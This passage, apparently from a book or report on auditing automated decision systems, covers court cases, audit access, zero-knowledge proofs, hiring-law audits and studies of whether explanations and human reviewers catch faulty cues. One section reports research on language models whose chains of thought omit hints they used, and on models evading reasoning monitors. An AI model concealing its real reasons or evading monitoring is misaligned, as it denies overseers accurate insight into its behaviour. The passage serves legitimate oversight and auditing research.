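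Criminal defendants can get less than that. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, although checking the inputs was not enough for Rodriguez. The court did require future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one about the secrecy of the formula.

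A federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to a group of teachers a year later. Houston's school district rated them by the change in their pupils' test scores, using a private company's secret software, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers couldn't recalculate their ratings, and the district couldn't easily correct an error in one, because it would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were right. He did not order the company to reveal its formula, since the district could instead stop using the ratings to dismiss people. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they couldn't verify.

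## The case for independent audits

The Houston teachers would have struggled to check their ratings even with the formula, because each rating depended partly on other teachers' results. Some researchers conclude that trained examiners must check complex systems because neither users nor the people affected can. Company shareholders already rely on auditors, who can demand to see the ledgers, because few shareholders could find a false entry themselves.

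Individuals lack the data to check these systems, as well as the skill. An asthmatic sent home because of the pneumonia model's low risk score would have seen only that score, which would not have looked odd. Only someone with thousands of patients' scores could have noticed that asthmatics as a group were getting low ones.

A system that is easy to understand may still not give auditors the access and records they need. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) therefore assess auditability separately from transparency to users, affected people and experts.

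### What an examiner needs

Suppose a hospital uses the invented pneumonia model from the first section, and an asthmatic patient dies at home. An examiner would need four things to find out why:

1. **A log of the decision**, with the patient's data, the output and the version of the model. It shows that the model put her risk at 5%, below the hospital's limit of 8%.
2. **The same version of the model.** The examiner changes the asthma entry to "no" and the predicted risk rises to 11%, so the asthma entry is what sent her home.
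3. **The training and test data.** They contain no column for treatment after admission, which explains the mistake.
4. **The design documents.** If the designers built the model only to forecast deaths under normal care, the hospital misused it. If they built it to decide admissions, they chose unsuitable data.

If the hospital has retrained the model since the death and kept no log, the examiner can't even be sure what it predicted.

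Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 for listed systems. For most of them, Article 12 doesn't specify what each entry must contain, so it doesn't expressly require the full input or the model version. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short, since some of Uber's decisions were about eight years old when the Dutch regulator fined the company.

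### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors can do with different kinds of access to a system. The paper is mainly about large AI models, but most of its distinctions apply to any automated decision system.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Running test sets, and searching for inputs that cause failures |
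| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | A better-guided search for failures |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the operator's computers, without copying the model | Tracing outputs through the model, studying its internal features, and retraining it to look for hidden abilities |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same analyses, on a copy the examiner can keep |
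| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

The researchers who made heatmaps of COVID X-rays needed the networks' internal numbers, which they had because they trained the networks themselves. An examiner who could only submit X-rays to a commercial product would have had to guess that side markers mattered.

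*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that it works with any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access can reveal a lot about a model that uses tabular data. If the model has 46 features, like the pneumonia model of 2015, an examiner could change each feature in turn for a sample of patients, and then try all 1,035 pairs. A photograph has no comparable list of things to change.

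Casper and colleagues reply that a limited number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Examiners also tend to find only the problems they designed their questions to find. And a developer who knows the questions in advance can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault.

An examiner looking for wrong cues needs outside-the-box access as well as access to the model. The model's internals could show that a network treats asthma as a good sign, but the examiner would need the data and some medical knowledge to work out that intensive care was the reason.

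Companies worry that examiners will leak their models. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest letting examiners run their analyses through a restricted connection, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, which also hold secret information.

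### Proofs about a secret rule

Some operators won't show their rule to anyone, and some have a good reason to keep it from the public. If a tax office published how it chooses whom to investigate, tax cheats could avoid attention. Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way for an operator to prove that it followed a rule without revealing it:

1. Before making any decisions, the operator turns the rule and a random secret key into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and publishes it. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the code, and the operator can't later swap in a different rule.
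2. The operator applies the rule to a person's data and tells her the decision.
3. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the rule in the envelope gives this decision for this person's data.
4. She, or someone acting for her, checks the proof against the published code with a computer program. The check fails if the operator used any other rule.
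5. If a court later orders the operator to disclose the rule, the court can confirm that it is the one in the envelope.

In symbols, the operator proves that it knows a rule f and a key r such that

C = commit(f, r) and f(x) = y

where C is the published code, x is the person's data and y is the decision. Everyone has to see the same C, or the operator could prepare a different envelope for each person.

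Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example commits to its formula and its limit of 56 points. If an applicant scores 56 and the bank refuses her anyway, it can't produce a valid proof. This protects people from favouritism and from rules changed after the fact.

The applicant who scored 50 would get a valid proof that the bank had applied its rule correctly, even though half of the debt on her file belonged to someone else. A formula that took ten points off everyone in one district would also pass, because it is the same for every applicant. The proof shows that the operator used one rule throughout, but not that the rule's cues are sound.

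Kroll and colleagues say that their tools can also help prevent certain kinds of unjust discrimination. For example, an operator might prove that its rule never uses race. But someone has to specify which property to prove, so a proof like this would not have uncovered the asthma problem before anyone suspected it.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) extend the idea to economic mechanisms, such as the rules of an auction, and include an example in which the operator never fully reveals the rules. The computation needed to produce proofs has been an obstacle to applying the idea to trained models. A summary of one system, written by its designers for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists reducing this computation and extending the system beyond logistic regression as remaining work.

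### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court heard a case in which the government kept its model secret and offered no proof. The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), combined official records from up to 17 categories, such as work, tax and housing, to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The ministry could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had described the model as a "simple decision tree" that gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less probable signs, and flagged people whose total reached a cut-off. If so, it resembled the scoring systems that doctors write by hand, and a person could probably have followed it. But the state refused to disclose the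 model or the signs it used, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges said they couldn't assess whether the state's description was correct. They also couldn't check the state's claim that a government inspectorate had validated the model.

The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and couldn't tell whether the safeguards dealt with it. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They also accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life.

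The law provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. A steering group gave advice, but the advice wasn't binding and the group's members came from organisations that wanted to catch fraud. The judgment therefore seems to leave room for a secret model if independent examiners can inspect it. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case, the government did not appeal.

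### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has let employers use certain automated tools to choose or score job candidates only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year and the employer publishes a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

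Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 women advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the published ratios and found that, in the worst case, 70% of them would be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

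Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too few records, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools records from several companies, even if few or none of the records are its own.

Even a perfect audit of this type would reveal little about which cues a tool uses. A tool that scored applicants by the typeface of their CVs could have excellent impact ratios if every group used the same typefaces. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the narrower term "disparate impact" audit because the law covers only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. Such an audit would not have helped Kyle Behm, whose complaint about personality tests concerned a mental health condition.

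Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an early search in which students checked 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law and found 14 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so these low numbers don't prove that they are breaking it.

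In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

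### Finding the systems

Governments can be equally hard to check. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to use automated decision-making. The percentages reported on Mondaq correspond to these numbers:

| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A mention, without confirming that it uses it | 9 |
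| Nothing | 10 |

None of the agencies had published a policy on when and how it uses automated decision systems. A royal commission had already recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language on their websites, after the Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt notices to people on benefits.

The commissioner read websites and did not examine any software, so some of the agencies that didn't mention automated decisions may not use them. But an outside examiner would have the same difficulty telling which agencies to visit. A change to Australian privacy law will help from 10 December 2026. Organisations it covers will have to state in their privacy policies if they let software make, or largely determine, decisions that significantly affect someone.

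### Effective challenge in banks

American banks have long had their own staff check their models. In guidance from 2011, regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who understand a model well enough to identify its limitations and have enough authority to get it changed. RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) reports that insurers and other financial companies also adopted the guidance as their standard.

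Three regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance still covers validation, which includes checking a model's "conceptual soundness", or whether its design makes sense, and comparing its outputs with what happened. Bank examiners thus recognise both sides of the dispute over whether to check a model's reasoning or test its results.

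But the new guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) presents the change as a way to fit checks to each bank's risks. That may spare small banks pointless paperwork, but it also gives each bank more say over how thorough those checks are.

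### Who pays the examiner

Banks pay their own validators, and companies usually pay the outside auditors who audit them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor in New York that declared tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Leniency may not be the reason, since a company whose tool did badly could have stopped using it instead of publishing the result.

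The same conflict arises when the organisation being audited supplies the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that when the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests, the giver can choose the version that suits them. An auditor who receives only the company's heatmaps is in much the same position as the borrower whose bank chose which counterfactual to send her. An auditor who can run the model can produce other explanations and test them.

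Finance has rules to limit auditors' conflicts of interest. American law restricts the relationships that auditors may have with the companies they audit, and a national board sets common standards for their work. Casper and colleagues point to these rules as a model for AI audits. The rules reduce the conflicts but don't remove them, since companies still pay their auditors.

Researchers with no fee at stake have found some of the clearest faults. The Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records, and Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's data because the file was public. But outsiders usually have to work with whatever information they can get. The Michigan team could measure how badly the sepsis model performed, but Epic still controlled access to the records of how it had built the model.

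## Whether explanations name the cues a model uses

Even an explanation that an examiner produces herself helps her only if it is faithful, meaning it names the cues the model actually used. This is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which cues a complex model has learned. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models whose cues they know, either because the model is very simple or because they planted the cue themselves.

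### Shapley values

Many attributions for tabular data are Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a model, the amount to divide is the difference between its output for one person and its average output:

1. Start from the average output, as if nothing were known about the person.
2. Reveal the person's features one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected output.
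3. Do this for every possible order of features, and average the movements for each feature.

As a formula, the share of feature j is

φ_j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that came before j, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. To calculate v(S), the method has to fill in the unknown features somehow, and there are two common ways to do it.

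Suppose a hospital's records contain two yes-or-no features, a disease marker and a hospital tag. Half the patients have both and the other half have neither. A model ignores the marker and outputs 1 for patients with the tag and 0 for those without it. Its average output is 0.5, so its output for a patient with both features is 0.5 above average, and this difference is the amount to divide between the two features.

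One version fills in unknown features with values that occur alongside the known ones. If the marker comes first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, because every patient with the marker also has the tag. The marker therefore gets 0.5 and the tag gets 0. If the tag comes first, these values are reversed. On average each feature gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the marker.

The other version varies the features independently, so the marker gives no information about the tag. The expected output therefore stays at 0.5 until the tag is known. The tag gets 0.5 whichever feature comes first, and the marker gets 0.

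| What the model reads | Realistic data: marker, tag | Independent features: marker, tag |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tag | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Only the marker | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| The average of the two | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With realistic data, a sound model and a faulty one get identical explanations. The independent version distinguishes them, but only by scoring patients who have the marker and no tag, and the data contains no such patients. This simple model gives them sensible scores, but a neural network trained without such patients could give them almost any score, and that score would still affect the attribution.

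*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises the problem to rankings of features. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for one model and the marker first for another, so it may change whenever the designer retrains. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. The designer can avoid the conflict by leaving the two features unranked, but then the ranking won't show an examiner whether the model relies more on the tag than on the marker.

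### Heatmaps of untrained networks

A basic check of an image heatmap is whether it depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights of an object-recognition network with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output end. After 17 stages none of the learned weights remained, so a heatmap that explains what the network learned should have changed completely.

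Maps of the gradient, which sensitivity analysis measures, changed when the network was randomized. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced much the same map throughout, so a doctor could not have used it to tell a trained network from a random one.

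Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. It adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The plus and minus signs on its maps show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. These signs soon lost any relation to the original ones, but people could still see a bird's outline after several blocks had become random, because multiplying by the image leaves its outline in the map. Adebayo and colleagues note that a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the copyright-tag study, gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the image in certain simple networks.

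In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model, and some looked very similar.

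*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the 2018 results depend on the task. The researchers put several objects in each image and trained different networks to recognise different ones, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object each network had to recognise, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So the 2018 test probably underrated this method. It is still good evidence that people can't judge a heatmap by how sensible it looks.

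Some standard measures of quality are based on the same mistake. In the "pointing game", one of the measures Li and colleagues used to compare methods, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies on the object. This assumes that a well-trained network relies on the object. A faithful map of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would have scored a miss.

### Planted cues

Passing the randomization tests shows only that a map depends on the model somehow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a wrong cue and tested whether maps revealed it. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, the network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached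 puberty. In other experiments, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

They then checked whether the network relied on the cue by adding it to images the network had put in other classes and counting how many moved to the class associated with the cue. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the images moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

The ideal heatmap for a faulty network would highlight only the tag. The table gives the similarity between this ideal map and the real maps for images with a tag. A score of 1 means two maps are identical, and random images usually score far below 0.1.

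| Method | Bone age, network uses the tag | Bone age, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't, and for dogs the scores were nearly the same. An examiner who saw a highlighted tag on a dog picture would have learned very little about whether the network used it. Every method performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

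Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But it can test only for concepts that someone thinks of, and it also had trouble with the blur.

The researchers conclude that these methods can't reliably reveal a cue that the examiner doesn't already suspect. Their test for unknown cues was strict because it used only images without the cue, where no heatmap could highlight a tag. In the copyright-tag study, the researchers examined pictures that contained the tag and found it without suspecting it beforehand. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well methods detect unknown cues and gives a more favorable assessment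 of some methods.

### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far might be faults of particular methods that better ones could avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of attribution methods has a common limit. The methods in this family have two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some comparison data.
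- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

Both sound desirable, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, have them.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from her blood pressure alone, and her predicted risk is 30%, the same as the average. Completeness requires the attribution to equal her risk minus the average, which is 0, so it looks as if blood pressure didn't matter. But the risk curve could be rising steeply, falling or flat at her blood pressure. Another patient has a predicted risk of 50%, so his attribution is 20 points, even if the curve is flat around his blood pressure and a small change in it would make no difference.

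Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near a given case, they can construct a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess whether a small change in a feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem holds only under four conditions. The feature must take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover the yes-or-no tag in the earlier example. The comparison data must include some values outside the range the examiner is asking about, which is nearly always the case. The model must come from a class flexible enough to include curves made of straight pieces, such as neural networks of moderate size. The examiner must know nothing else about how training shapes the model. If she knows the model is linear, for example, she can work out exactly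 how it behaves from the attributions.

A result about every possible network might not apply to the networks that training produces. The researchers proved that for one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

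The image results are less damaging than they seem, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. Someone looking for a hospital tag cares about a region, and a map can identify the right region even if it is wrong about individual pixels.

### Confirming a suspicion

Defenders of post hoc explanations can accept all this, because they need an attribution only to suggest a cue for the examiner to test. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend running the model many times on altered inputs, and prove that this works if the output can't change too abruptly. For one feature, the chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to it is

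1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where n is the number of altered inputs, δ is how far the examiner varies the feature, ε is the smallest change in output she cares about, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five altered inputs give a 92% chance. To test ten features together, such as the ten pixels of a small watermark, she would need roughly 20,000. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so an explanation that narrows the search is worth having even if it is often wrong.

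In the planted-cue study, missing a cue the network uses is a more serious error than highlighting one it ignores. If a heatmap highlights a tag that the network ignores, the examiner wastes an hour editing images and finds nothing. But she has no reason to try an edit at all if the heatmap fails to show that the network relies on blur.

Another response is to report how certain an explanation is. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) switched off random neurons to get 100 slightly different versions of a network, made a relevance map for each, and kept only the pixels that counted in favour of the answer in 95% of them. For a photograph of a castle, the ordinary map also highlighted a lamppost, but this more cautious map left it out. Deleting the cautious maps' top-ranked pixels lowered the network's output faster than deleting the ordinary maps' top-ranked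 pixels, which is some evidence that the cautious maps are more faithful. But a network might really use lampposts as a weak sign of castles, and an examiner looking for wrong cues would want the map to show that.

### Language models that state their reasons

Many large language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in plain English, before they answer. If that text were faithful, an examiner could read it to learn which cues the model used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it is. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a question, looked at cases where the model had used the hint, and counted how often its stated reasoning mentioned this. They tried six kinds of hint, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). As the 2025 paper's title indicates, the models sometimes used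 a hint without mentioning it.

The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another, then "yes" again with the rivers swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length gave more faithful explanations than others, but still not entirely faithful ones.

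Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the right answer. In those cases the written steps did not produce the answer, though readers may not notice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the steps that seem important with those that affect the answer, and its title warns against treating readable text as an account of how the model works.

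A user, such as a doctor, may instead ask for reasons after the model has answered. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without the sentence, three models chose that option on about 22% of questions, and adding it raised the share by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their choices, three of the four tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

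A model might still draw on the expert's opinion internally when composing an explanation that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for this inside the models and found a pattern that predicted which option the expert had named. In one model, altering this pattern clearly affected the explanation process. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled data reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it had nothing to do with the expert. The question remains open, and an examiner who skipped the scrambled comparison would have mistaken the whole effect for evidence that the model used the expert's opinion.

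Larger models may do better on a different kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then gives them the edited text to see if it does. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This test is useful because anyone can repeat it. But a successful edit, like the bank's letter about income, may leave out the cue an examiner most needs to know about.

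Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that reasoning can seem faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI warned in September 2026 that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, and admitted a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the model card. The warning was based largely on tests that instructed the models to evade monitoring.

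Researchers have also trained language models to translate a network's internal numbers into English. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model describes an internal state in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a state and still be false.

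Researchers prefer to check an explanation by intervening. In one experiment, a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas, so the researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed as it did. This test works on the same principle as adding a copyright tag to a picture of a sports car, but it takes far more work.

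### A test for a particular use

Nobody can show that an explanation method is faithful in general, but a hospital could find out whether it is good enough for a particular job, such as checking chest X-ray networks for shortcuts. The planted-cue study provides most of the design:

1. List the kinds of wrong cue that would be dangerous in this job. They should include ones that are hard to see, such as brightness, and ones that nearly always accompany a real sign of disease.
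2. Train many networks on the hospital's own kind of data, planting one of these cues in half of them.
3. Add or remove the cue in test images to confirm which networks rely on it.
4. Give the explanations to the people who would do the checking, without telling them which networks are faulty or what the cues are.
5. Count the faulty networks they catch and the sound ones they wrongly suspect, and compare the results with those of people who had no explanations.

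Suppose, using invented numbers, that checkers catch 18 of 20 faulty networks and wrongly suspect 3 of 20 sound ones. If one in ten networks in real use is faulty, they would flag 90 of the 100 faulty networks and 135 of the 900 sound ones in a group of 1,000. Most flags would be false, but testing each flagged network on edited images would show whether it was faulty. Of the 775 networks they passed, 10 would be faulty, or 1.3%, compared with 10% before the check.

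Twenty faulty networks are too few for a critical use, because the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99% when 18 are caught. The hospital should also decide before the test how many missed faults it can accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the result is.

To test a language model that sorts patients by urgency, a hospital could plant a colleague's mistaken opinion in the notes as the cue. It would then find the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer and count how often the stated reasons mentioned it. A pass would apply only to cues like those planted. A method that finds hospital tags may still miss a blurred background, and the hospital would have to repeat the test for a new model or a new type of scanner.

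## Whether people notice a wrong cue when they are shown it

Suppose a faithful explanation shows a doctor that a network based its diagnosis on a hospital tag. The patient benefits only if the doctor sees that the tag is a bad reason and rejects the diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether people do this, and most of the results are discouraging.

The experiments measure different outcomes. Trust is how much confidence people say they have in a system, agreement is how often their decisions match its advice, and correct rejection is how often they reject wrong advice. The argument for human checking depends on correct rejection, because someone who trusts a system more and agrees with it more often may just be repeating its mistakes.

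Better overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose software gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is correct for 90 of them. Without explanations, doctors accept 80% of its advice, whether right or wrong. Explanations make the advice more convincing, so doctors accept 90%.

| Invented figures for 100 patients | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 90) | 72 | 81 |
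| Wrong advice rejected (out of 10) | 2 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 82 |

The doctors make eight more correct decisions, but they catch only half as many of the software's mistakes.

This may account for much of the early evidence in favour of explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight experiments in which explanations improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI would have done better still on its own. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would probably have raised their scores.

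### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues published the most direct medical test in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). On their own, they were right about 73% of the time.

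They then assessed six patients using ratings from an AI model. Three sets of ratings came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
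|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet when the model was biased, clinicians were only about two points more accurate with heatmaps than without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

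Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. To find the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. A written statement that the rating depended mostly on the patient's age might have been easier to reject, but the researchers tested only heatmaps.

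### A readable model of apartment prices

People who can read a model's whole formula don't have to guess what a highlighted area means. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also compared a version with two features to one with eight. With one exception, they chose apartments for which both versions gave the same predictions, so that only the presentation differed.

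People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature version without its formula, but they followed its advice no more closely.

To test whether people would reject a wrong price, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Anyone could have worked this out from the formula, but people who saw it stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't, so their estimates were worse. They also did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, for which people without any model made the best estimates. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country,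 had similar results.

The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd layout. The participants were not property experts and earned a flat fee however well they did, so they had little reason to study the formula closely. Doctors have more at stake, but the clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment also failed to recover from biased advice.

### When people and the AI are equally good

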